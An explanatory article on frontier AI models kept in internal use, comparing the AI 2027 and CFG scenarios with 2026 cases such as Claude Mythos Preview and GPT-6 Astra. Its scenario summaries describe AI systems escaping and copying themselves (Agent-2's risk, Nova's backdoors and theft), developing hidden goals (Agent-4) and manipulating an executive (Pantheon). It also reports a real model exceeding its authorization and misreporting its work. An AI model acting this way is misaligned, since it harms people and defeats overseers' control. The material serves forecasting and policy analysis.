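# Internal deployment and withheld frontier models as an assumption in AI scenarios

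## Internal use, restricted access and general release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models and sell access by subscription or by usage, while the models stay on computers the developers control. Lawmakers define the category by the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A model can pass that threshold and still be less capable than its rivals, so "frontier" here refers to the most capable models, not to every model above the legal threshold.

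A developer usually puts a new model on general release, which means any paying or registered user can use it. The developer can also grant restricted access to selected outside organisations or vetted users, or keep the model for its own staff. Internal deployment means that staff use the model for real work, beyond testing it.

The choice between internal use, restricted access and general release matters most to people who write or judge dated narrative scenarios, which tell the future of AI as a story with dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain until its systems outdo humans at every task. The story is concrete so that readers can check years later who was right. Any such story rests on plot assumptions, which are choices about how an actor behaves that the author takes as given and on which later events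 depend.

> At the date in question, the leading developer has a usable model better than anything it sells, has decided not to release it generally, and is using it to do AI research inside the company.

A scenario based on this assumption needs a developer to have a better model than the public does, keep it off the market, and use it for research. If no better model exists, the public already sees the best one. If the developer sells the model, rivals can get the same help from it. If the developer's staff don't use the model for research, it won't speed up their work, even if it is very capable.

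### From training to launch

The sentence has "usable" rather than "finished" because training has no clean end. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, try them out, and continue training. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps patching its models after nominally finishing them, and from January 2027 its model Agent-2 gets new weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) every day. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) expect much the same of real systems kept inside a company, because the company can retrain and rewire a model continuously when no customers need a stable version of it.

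Real dates for these stages are scarce, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, gives a good set. Anthropic first trained the model on text and other data, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. It kept several versions from this process, including a "helpful only" one with no safeguards. Because the model showed early signs of unusual strength, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. An early version then went into internal use on February 24, 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. On April 7, Anthropic published the system card and announced access for a limited set of partners.

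The first outside use came six weeks after the first internal use. Models ordinarily go on to general release, but Mythos Preview did not. Staff were working with the model before the company had finished assessing it, and their reports became part of the assessment. A scenario in which the model begins useful work only after all the safety tests are complete does not match this order of events.

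Every model is internal for a time because its developer has to finish training it, test it and write up the results. In California, the developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual internal period at "months" for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but gives no figures for any of them.

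A withheld model is one that its developer could release but has decided not to, either for now or permanently. An ordinary delay before launch does not satisfy the assumption. If it did, the assumption would be true of every developer in every year, and so too general to support any particular conclusion. If a developer would launch a model as soon as it passed its remaining tests, the model is delayed rather than withheld.

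### What counts as internal deployment

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Taken literally, this excludes a model that staff use every day if a few partners also have it, as was the case with Mythos Preview. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic describes heavy use inside the company for coding and data generation alongside a limited preview for certain customers. A looser definition that allows some outside access is better for judging scenarios, because a partner's access does not stop the model from working on its developer's research.

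Kwon and Casper also point out that the version a company uses internally often differs from the public one, even when the underlying model is the same. Staff may have the helpful-only version. They may also let it write to experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. A general release therefore removes the largest difference between staff and public access, but not every difference.

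### Five ways a model can stay inside

People use "withheld" and "internal" loosely for at least five situations. Four questions separate them.

| Case | Who can use the model? | For what? | For how long? | Do outsiders know it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delay | Staff and invited testers | Testing, refinement, some staff work | Weeks or months, with a launch in view | Sometimes; the launch settles it |
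| Exploratory model | Staff, perhaps only a few teams | Experiments, and staff work if it turns out well | Until a better version replaces it; no launch was ever in view | Only if the company mentions it |
| Restricted access | Staff and selected outsiders | Inside, anything; outside, what the terms allow | Open-ended, often until safeguards improve | Yes |
| Limited version only | Staff have the full model, the public a smaller or more guarded one | Inside, anything; outside, general use | As long as the full model stays off general release | The limited version, yes; the full one, perhaps |
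| Long-term withholding for research | Staff, perhaps some officials | AI research above all | Indefinitely, possibly for the model's whole working life | Perhaps not |

Exploratory models are the hardest of these to classify. Anthropic told Axios that "we internally train and evaluate many different exploratory versions" and that it does not intend to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its example was Model 2, which appears to be stronger than anything it offers outsiders. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks the model carries out on its own) and data generation. Much of that work at an AI company is AI research, so Model 2 arguably meets all three parts of the assumption, regardless of why it was built. However, *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports that the company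 rates it only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, which some outsiders can use. The same summary mentions Model 1, a clearer example of an experimental model, which Anthropic does not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff. A scenario writer can cite Model 2 to show that a company will keep a better model for internal use, but it does not support assuming a large gap between that model and those available to outsiders.

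Restricted access can also satisfy the assumption, provided that the developer uses the model for its own research as well. But outsiders then know that the model exists, and some of them can measure what it does, so the scenario can't treat it as secret. The scenario's author also has to decide who the partners are. A bank that uses the model to find software flaws doesn't help a competing laboratory, but a cloud company with its own AI division might.

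One way a company can release a limited version of a model is distillation, in which it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The large model, or "teacher", works through many tasks, sometimes with extra time or several attempts at each. The developer keeps the good answers and trains the "student" on them until it produces similar answers using a fraction of the computing power. The student is usually worse than the teacher at the hardest tasks, so the company can sell the student and keep the teacher's full ability for itself. *AI 2027* also describes distillation as a way of making better models. The developer uses a lot of computing power to get unusually good answers from a model, trains a successor to produce similar answers with much less, and repeats the process.

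The other way to limit a release is to keep the full model and add safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one model, with stronger safeguards on Fable 5. Safeguards that block hacking or weapons work may leave a customer with nearly all of the model's value for AI research. In that case, the company has withheld some abilities, but not the AI research ability that the scenario depends on. The test for either kind of limited version is therefore whether a rival laboratory could use it to speed up its own research about as much as it could with the full model.

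In 2019 OpenAI set an early precedent by releasing smaller versions of its text generator GPT-2 before the full model, because it was unsure what people would do with it. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls the worry reasonable for its time, although the model turned out to be harmless. GPT-2 could not do research, so keeping the full version to itself did not speed up OpenAI's work.

In its pure form, the assumption is that a company withholds a model for a long time and uses it for research. OpenBrain does this with Agent-2, citing the model's dangers but also wanting to concentrate on its own research. Only a small circle knows the model's full abilities. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected that a growing number of the most advanced systems would be used only inside the companies that developed them, possibly for their entire period of use. They based this forecast on companies' incentives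 and acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal deployment at the time.

A model can also move from one case to another. Restricted access may widen into general release, and an ordinary delay becomes withholding when the company drops its launch plan. An author should date each change, because rivals, customers and officials can react to it only after it happens.

### The progress multiplier

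Scenarios express the value of an internal model as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in 1.5 weeks without that help. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier more precisely by comparing two versions of the leading project, one whose AI systems speed up algorithmic work and one with no AI from after 2024. Neither version may scale up its computing power by much. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second version would take to match one week of the first version's algorithmic progress.

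The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of current AI progress. If the other half, growth in computing power, continues as before, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by about a quarter (half of 1 plus half of 1.5 is 1.25). The multiplier also measures the speed of the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose an AI that makes coding about 100 times faster and still arrive at a multiplier of only 5, because the other steps become the bottleneck. The multiplier is a relative speed and does not change the limits of what better algorithms can do. With a multiplier of 100, a company would reach those limits 100 times sooner.

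Nobody can observe how the project would go without AI, so every value is an estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland base theirs on reasoning about the research process and on surveys of researchers. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment.

A company's progress multiplier comes from using its model. Withholding the model keeps rivals' multipliers down but does not directly raise the company's own. OpenBrain, for example, already has a multiplier of 1.5 from Agent-1 before it sells the model. If a company works at multiplier m and its nearest rival at r, then over T weeks the company pulls ahead by (m − r) × T weeks' worth of unaided progress. In early 2027 of the scenario, Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace, while the latest Agent-1 could only double it. A rival with nothing better than the latest Agent-1, using it equally well, would fall behind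 by another ten weeks' worth of unaided progress every ten weeks. If OpenBrain sold Agent-2, r would rise towards 3 and the rival would fall behind much more slowly. This calculation leaves out differences in computing power and the chance that the rival is withholding a good model of its own.

### The internal-public gap and the lead

The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internal model and its own best model on general release. It is easy to confuse with the lead, which is the distance between the most advanced developer and its nearest rival. *AI 2027* places other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. That figure describes OpenBrain's lead and does not show how far behind the public is.

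Suppose a company has a new model working in January and puts it on sale in May, and its nearest rival reaches the same level in July. The company's lead over its rival is six months, and the gap between having the model and selling it is four months. If the company had released the model in January, there would have been no gap, but its lead in January would still have been six months. Two companies that withhold equally strong models have wide gaps and no lead over each other. Outsiders who rank companies by the models on sale can therefore misjudge the lead whenever the gaps differ.

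Either gap can be measured in months or in capability, and each month represents more capability as research speeds up. A four-month gap contains four months of algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 1 and a year's worth at a multiplier of 3. An author who keeps the gap at four months while the multiplier rises is therefore widening the gap in capability.

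## How AI 2027 and other scenarios keep the best model in-house

For the first year and a half of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain sells its best models after short delays. It stops in January 2027. In other scenarios, companies keep their best model in-house for different reasons, or sell it throughout.

### OpenBrain's releases

In late 2025 the best model OpenBrain sells is Agent-0. The company has just trained Agent-1, which is good at many things but especially at helping with AI research, which OpenBrain prioritized. By early 2026 several rival products match or beat Agent-0, including an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. In late 2026, as rivals catch up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much and is easier to adapt to particular jobs.

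These releases look far apart, but AI 2027 explains in a note that it leaves out smaller ones for brevity and expects the company to release models more often than every eight months. The months without a listed release in 2026 are therefore not evidence of withholding.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is still training Agent-2 in January 2027 and decides not to release it "yet". By March it has Agent-3, which writes code better than the best human programmers. In April the safety team assumes Agent-3 will stay in-house for the foreseeable future, and in May the company has no near-term plans to release either model. In July the trailing American companies launch models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and releases Agent-3-mini,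 a distilled model less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper.

The table follows the story to December 2027, in the branch where OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Date | Best model inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain model on general release | Progress multiplier inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Agent-0 | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, with continual updates | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | Updated Agent-1 | Agent-1, with Agent-1-mini as a cheaper option | About 2 by January |
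| January 2027 | Agent-2, still in training | Agent-1 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | Not given |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | Agent-3-mini | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Agent-3-mini | Not given |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Agent-3-mini, plus small models designed by Agent-5 | Not given |

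The rows for 2026 may omit a small gap between OpenBrain's internal and public models. OpenBrain keeps improving Agent-1 for its own use, and it is unclear how quickly customers get each update. In a note to its early 2026 section, AI 2027 dates the start of the internal-public gap to that period, a year before the decision on Agent-2.

In AI 2027, rivals force OpenBrain to release a model twice. In early 2026 it releases its best model, but in July 2027 it sells a distilled copy and keeps the original. Each time it releases enough to stay ahead of everything else on the market, and in 2027 it releases no more than that. If a company behaves this way, how long it withholds its best model depends on how fast its rivals catch up. The public waits about six months, from January to July 2027, for something better than Agent-1, which is within the 3 to 9 months that AI 2027 places other companies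 behind OpenBrain. An author who borrows this plot should therefore decide how fast rivals catch up before deciding how long the best model stays in-house.

OpenBrain does not keep its models secret from everyone. It presents Agent-2 to the American government in February, the same month that Chinese spies steal it. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to some copies of Agent-3. In December senior politicians, officials and military leaders can use Agent-5 on expensive, restricted terms.

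The dates in *AI 2027* should be read with some caution. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, since it mostly extends existing trends, and the first model that OpenBrain truly withholds appears just after that point. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, while their median estimates were somewhat later. If real events run late, it is fairer to compare the order of the releases and the rivals' distance behind the leader with the story than to compare the exact months.

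### The authors' reasons

OpenBrain publicly says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. The company's safety team has found that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. AI 2027 puts both "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks, and adds in brackets that the company really wants to focus on its own AI research.

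The plot gives good grounds for their scepticism. Keeping customers away from Agent-2 does little to reduce the danger of escape, because the model runs on OpenBrain's servers whether or not anyone outside pays for it. Withholding does more to prevent misuse, since customers might use the model for hacking. But in July the company releases Agent-3-mini, although early results from outside evaluators suggest that it is extremely dangerous. One evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs what look like effective instructions for making one. AI 2027 defends the release on the grounds that Agent-3-mini strongly resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), so terrorists can't get much from it while it stays on the company's servers. If that protection is enough to justify a release in July, danger alone is a weak explanation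 for withholding Agent-2 in January, unless OpenBrain developed the protection in between.

In the note to early 2026, OpenBrain treats its models' ability to speed up AI research as a reason not to inform the public. Safety researchers had long worried that a company would use AI this way internally, leaving people unable to follow what was happening or make it safe. OpenBrain's models are best at AI research, so the public falls furthest behind on the ability that matters most to the plot.

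*AI 2027* says less about why a release would get in the way of research. The best clue is a note on Agent-3-mini, which says that OpenBrain distilled the model so that running it would not hold up work inside the company. Customers and researchers compete for the same computing power, and a smaller model leaves more of it for research. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text for general readers, makes the point more broadly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He expects companies to release few new models in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period when AI improves AI faster and faster, because "they'd rather spend those resources exploding faster". This is a passing opinion, and he does not calculate what the company would gain or lose.

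AI 2027 gives two further reasons only in a note. OpenBrain is still getting large improvements from further training, so it has no particular reason to launch a product now. Releases also often come a few months after internal results, partly because of red teaming, where testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Either of those reasons would justify an ordinary delay, but neither alone would make Agent-2 a withheld model, so its status in January is unclear. A normal delay of a few months would end in spring, but by May OpenBrain has a better model and still no plan to release Agent-2. By then an ordinary delay explains little, and the case for withholding rests on danger and research. A scenario that copies the January decision needs one of those two reasons, because the others justify only a few months' delay.

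The January passage of AI 2027 does not present OpenBrain's decision to keep Agent-2 in-house as an attempt to deny competitors a research tool, although that is one of the decision's main effects. OpenBrain certainly wants to beat its competitors, and AI 2027 stresses in its early 2026 section that the company's research is moving faster than theirs.

### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

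*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios that start in mid-2025, each with two endings. CFG wrote them so that policy-makers could test a policy against several futures. In all five, the leading American developer is a fictional company called FrontierAI. CFG notes that its outside advisers do not necessarily endorse the result, but they include Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so where the two works agree, they should not count as two independent forecasts.

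*Take-off* is the closest to *AI 2027*. By the end of 2025, its leading companies are already limiting customers' use of their models to save computing power for experiments. Demand surges in 2027, customers complain about the limits, and the next generation of models is expected to strain capacity further. FrontierAI decides not to release its newest model. It skips the slow work of adding safeguards for the public and tunes the model for its own staff. Executives accept that outsiders will see less of the company's progress. They have already secured funding for new data centres through 2028, and they believe private demonstrations will be enough to raise more. *Take-off* explains the decision more fully than *AI 2027* does, because it identifies the shortage of computing power and describes how a company with no new product keeps its investors.

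Government pressure then leads FrontierAI to release models. American officials fear that Chinese open-weight models will become the world's default, so FrontierAI offers to publish one of its own. The model relies largely on methods that are already public, so publishing it gives away few secrets. Users have to run it on their own machines or find someone else to run it, so FrontierAI uses little of its computing power on them. The model is five months out of date when it appears in late 2027. A year later the President, worried about how much power has built up inside the company, asks it to sell access to its far stronger internal system, Pantheon. In return he offers contracts and fewer legal obstacles to adoption. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him to agree.

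In *Diplomacy*, companies hold back their best models mainly for safety reasons. By late 2025 they are using models without safeguards for their own research and selling weaker products, while their commercial and safety teams argue over what to release. Around New Year 2027 FrontierAI gives its latest model, Nova, to a US government testing body, which finds that it could speed up the creation of dangerous pathogens if someone got past its safeguards. The testers ask for more time, and the company delays the launch until September. By then Nova has already planted backdoors in the company's systems while helping staff with security. After the launch, a customer's demand for quick profits leads it to find one of these backdoors, copy itself to outside servers and start stealing money. Wide release on less secure servers gave Nova the opportunity to escape, though keeping it in-house would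 not have prevented the original sabotage.

In *Diplomacy*, governments impose the longer withholding. In 2029 another American developer, EthosAI, announces that it can't make its newest model safe enough for the public. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to break the safeguards, and the company fears that a single successful attempt could help terrorists build a biological weapon. It asks for a halt to internal development as well as releases. The United States and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but they don't restrict internal development, so companies can still use these models for research, which is the use that matters in *AI 2027*.

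In *Arms race*, the best models are withheld for national security reasons. In mid-2026 FrontierAI shows officials that its latest model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The President responds by starting a secret project with the three leading American companies, in government data centres with no outside network connection. China merges its companies' efforts and stops them from publishing model weights. By mid-2027 people have noticed that the leading companies are releasing very little, and rumours spread that governments are keeping the advances for themselves. Companies in this scenario have limited freedom to respond to a rival's launch with a release of their own, so the competitive pressure that leads to Agent-3-mini in *AI 2027* would have much less effect. In one of the two endings, the companies begin selling these models only after Washington and Beijing agree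 to a truce.

In the other two scenarios, companies sell their best models. In *Big AI*, agents speed up research inside the leading companies by 50% compared with 2024 systems, which is close to OpenBrain's multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, when OpenBrain still releases its best model. Three American companies are level with one another and two more are close behind, and researchers take technical secrets with them when they change jobs. The companies also need records of agents doing real tasks for real users to train on, and they give customers discounts to get them. Withholding a model would cut off much of that supply. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain partly makes up for this by paying people billions of dollars a year to record themselves doing long tasks. *Take-off* describes the same need for users' data in 2026 but is vaguer about what replaces it once FrontierAI stops releasing its newest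 models.

In *Plateau*, progress slows and companies concentrate on products, so a firm has little research advantage to protect. In one ending, however, OmniAI, a company that normally publishes its models, limits a release because it worries that the new model is persuasive and good at finding software flaws. It publishes the weights but holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Outside programmers quickly build their own replacement, so holding back the software does little to limit what people can do with the model.

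In these scenarios, the best models are withheld for long periods when AI does a large share of AI research, when a state claims the technology for itself, or when governments decide the public can't safely have it. In *Big AI*, companies use AI to speed up research but still sell their best models, so a modest research benefit isn't enough to make withholding the obvious choice.

### Testing what the assumption carries

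One way to find out how much of a scenario's plot depends on withholding is to reverse a single decision to withhold a model, then check the stated cause of each later event in order. Only events whose causes remain would still happen, perhaps on different dates.

Suppose OpenBrain releases Agent-2 in January 2027. Customers can use the full model for anything, including AI research, but the weights stay on OpenBrain's servers. Suppose also that OpenBrain has enough spare computing power to serve these customers without slowing its own work. This second assumption is generous, but it separates the effect of release from the effect of having fewer chips for research.

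The race with China, which drives most of the later decisions in AI 2027, does not depend on OpenBrain withholding Agent-2. Chinese spies are already inside OpenBrain, and even if the model were publicly available, China would still want to steal the weights so that it could run Agent-2 on its own chips, where OpenBrain could not monitor its use or cut it off. In the original story, withholding Agent-2 keeps it from China for no more than a month or so. DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the stolen weights, is two months behind OpenBrain in August and progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

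If Agent-2 were public, OpenBrain could still use thousands of copies of it to develop Agent-3. The danger from Agent-4 would also remain. AI 2027 describes Agent-4's training as rewarding success at difficult tasks more reliably than honesty, and Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own. Outsiders who had studied Agent-2 might have produced better safety methods in time, but they would not have found the same problem in Agent-2 itself. AI 2027 describes that model as mostly aligned, meaning it largely has the goals its developers intended.

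Competition from other American companies changes more. They can now use Agent-2 in their own research from January, instead of waiting until July for models that approach it. The scenario gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 3 in January and February, 4 from March to May, and 10 in June. If rivals have only the latest Agent-1 and a multiplier of 2, OpenBrain's lead grows by roughly 69 weeks of unaided progress over those six months. If they have Agent-2 and a multiplier of 3, it grows by about 43 weeks. This again assumes equal skill and computing power, which overstates the rivals' progress. Releasing Agent-2 removes more than a third of the added lead. Most of the rest comes from Agent-3, which OpenBrain still keeps in-house.

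The rivals would probably launch strong products before July, and OpenBrain would then have to respond sooner, perhaps by releasing Agent-3-mini in spring. The trailing companies' campaign for rules to slow OpenBrain down would also be somewhat weaker, because in the original story it comes from their fear that they can no longer compete.

The public would be less surprised if OpenBrain had sold Agent-2 from January. In May, the President's advisers take comfort from the fact that OpenBrain has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3, which gives them time before any job losses. With Agent-2 already on sale, they would not have that time. Employers would be working out what it could replace, and investors would know that something had changed before the July announcement. But AI 2027 says people underestimate AI in May both because few have access to the newest models and because the whole idea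 sounds like science fiction. Releasing Agent-2 would weaken only the first reason. The October shock would also remain, since it comes from a leak about Agent-4.

Withholding Agent-2 only partly explains why the government responds slowly in AI 2027. The White House knows about the model from February but takes the matter fully seriously only in August, when AI systems plainly dominate AI research. In the months before, a doubling or tripling of research speed had been easy to dismiss, and releasing Agent-2 would not make it look more dramatic to people who had already seen the model. Release would make more difference to Congress, which according to a note is too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too "out of the loop" to stop OpenBrain. Public access would address only the last of these obstacles, perhaps leading to hearings in spring. Alexander doubts that there would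 be time for safety legislation in any case if progress went this fast. Release would also let Britain's AI institute see Agent-2, since OpenBrain has promised it models only before outside deployment.

Releasing Agent-2 would also cause events that are not in AI 2027. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and customers could run many copies at once. A serious attack in the spring of 2027 might lead the government to step in months before October. In CFG's *Diplomacy*, a release similarly leads to an incident, which leads to a pause. The test is most reliable for the first few months, because as the altered story continues, it becomes less safe to assume that the events kept from the original would still happen as written.

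It also matters whether the author reverses one decision to withhold a model or the whole policy. After withholding Agent-2, OpenBrain makes much the same choice with Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5. If it released each of them as soon as it was usable, American rivals would have nearly the same research help as OpenBrain throughout, and customers would learn little from the July announcement or the October leak. The economy would also change more gradually. Alexander points out that AI 2027 models very advanced AI arriving in an otherwise normal human world, rather than one that slightly weaker AI has already reorganised. That contrast depends on the public having missed several generations of models, not just Agent-2.

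The test is harder to run on *Take-off*. FrontierAI withholds its model because it lacks the capacity to serve it, so an author can't have the company release it in 2027 and leave everything else unchanged. The author would also have to add chips, reduce demand or take computing power away from research, and each of these would change the story differently. OpenBrain's decision in January 2027 to withhold its model is easier to reverse because *AI 2027* never says exactly how much research the company would lose by releasing it.

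## Which models were held back in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented cases of developers holding back strong models date from 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. It had not done this before, so there is little comparable material from 2025. Over the following months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld at least one frontier model from most of their customers. They gave different reasons, and most of the delays were short.

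The table shows each model's status as of late November 2026. The last column gives the closest match among the five ways a model can stay inside a company.

| Model | Stated reason | Use inside the company | Outside access | First internal use to general release | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Yes, broadly, from February 24 | More than 40 organisations in April, more than 200 by early June | Never on general release; 3.5 months until the comparable Fable 5 | Restricted access |
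| Claude Mythos 5 | Danger of misuse, especially hacking | Yes, heavily | Selected organisations; the public has the same model with more safeguards, as Fable 5 | Start unknown; Fable 5 went on sale June 9 | Limited version only |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Exploratory, never meant for release | Yes, heavily | None planned | No release planned | Exploratory model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible critical hacking ability | Yes, with some work paused | General release in September; strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers | Start unknown; about a month's delay | Ordinary delay, then limited version only |
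| GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not stay reliably within its instructions | Unknown | None known | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months | Nearest to an exploratory model |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Further testing | Yes, for coding | Testers, governments and trusted partners, then paying users | Start unknown; two weeks from announcement | Ordinary delay |

Mythos Preview seems to be the only one of these models whose developer has given a date for first internal use. For the others, a scenario author can measure the public's wait only from the announcement, which makes the wait look shorter than it was.

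### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at hacking. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That skill is as useful for attacking software as for repairing it, so Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic adds in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic could therefore lift the restriction later without changing those rules.

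Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the first group given access to Mythos Preview had more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Google. Google's inclusion matters for scenarios because Google builds competing frontier models. The terms ruled out using Mythos Preview for AI research, but Google's engineers could still learn roughly what it could do. Other organisations then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By early June, the company had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

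Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview throughout. The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes Anthropic as saying it used the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less human involvement than it gave earlier models. Anthropic also had to judge whether the model was speeding up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, the threshold set in its policy. It concluded that the model had not reached that threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

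That threshold allows a rough comparison with OpenBrain. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* supposes, a company needs a progress multiplier of 3 to double its overall pace (half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2), and OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 when it withholds Agent-2. By Anthropic's assessment, then, Mythos Preview helped research less than Agent-2 does in the story, and Anthropic had less to gain than OpenBrain by keeping its model from rivals.

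In April Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months, but it moved to a general release without waiting for them. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that on May 28 the company announced "swift progress" on safeguards and promised models of this level to all customers within weeks. Fable 5 went on general release on June 9, nine weeks after the restricted launch of Mythos Preview and about three and a half months after staff began using that model. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so it probably spent less time inside the company before release.

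According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a customer asks the public version about certain dangerous topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set this filter cautiously and expected it to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so it probably leaves most of the model's value for AI research intact. Anthropic worked with the American government to give the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the less guarded configuration.

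Both models were suspended later in June. For a scenario writer, this counts as an interrupted release, because customers and competitors had already used Fable 5 and knew what it could do, and Anthropic was soon selling its successors. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 under the same arrangement, with one model on general release and a less guarded version for approved users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). It did the same in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and cybersecurity professionals could apply for the less guarded version, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

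Other developers also began releasing models to a small group first. The Information reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a few partners in a limited preview. The Information called such launches a "new normal" after a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic. Scenario writers can treat a short restricted period as common practice for launches after mid-2026, without using an unusual danger to explain it.

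### Model 2

Model 2 is closer to OpenBrain's Agent-2 in one respect, because customers have no access to it. According to Axios, Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks in its August 2026 risk report, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi describes that earlier jump as worth several release cycles, so even a much smaller one could make Model 2 considerably better than any model on sale.

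Anthropic was unsure how strong Model 2 was. It was less confident in this assessment than in those in its earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models. A scenario set in late 2026 can therefore include a company that does not know how much stronger its internal models are than its public ones.

Danger was not the stated reason for keeping this exploratory model internal. The report says only that Anthropic had no current plans to release it, a weaker claim than thezvi's summary that Model 2 "is going to be internal-use only". Even if Anthropic never releases it, Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2, both released after the report, may have caught up with it.

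An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT drew the same conclusion from this case that a scenario writer would, telling Axios that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, it would most likely reach AGI first. This is one commentator's guess, and a model only somewhat better than Mythos 5 is weak evidence for it.

### The Astra models

OpenAI held back two models with almost the same name. In August it slowed the release of one of them, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its system for rating models' dangers. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

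On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the critical rating but still announced a broad release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that only trusted testers would have the strongest hacking abilities at first. After an ordinary delay of about a month, customers could therefore use the model without some of its hacking abilities, which OpenAI was still withholding.

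OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These problems affect staff as much as customers, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. If they stopped, GPT-6.1 Astra was a failed product and does not support the assumption.

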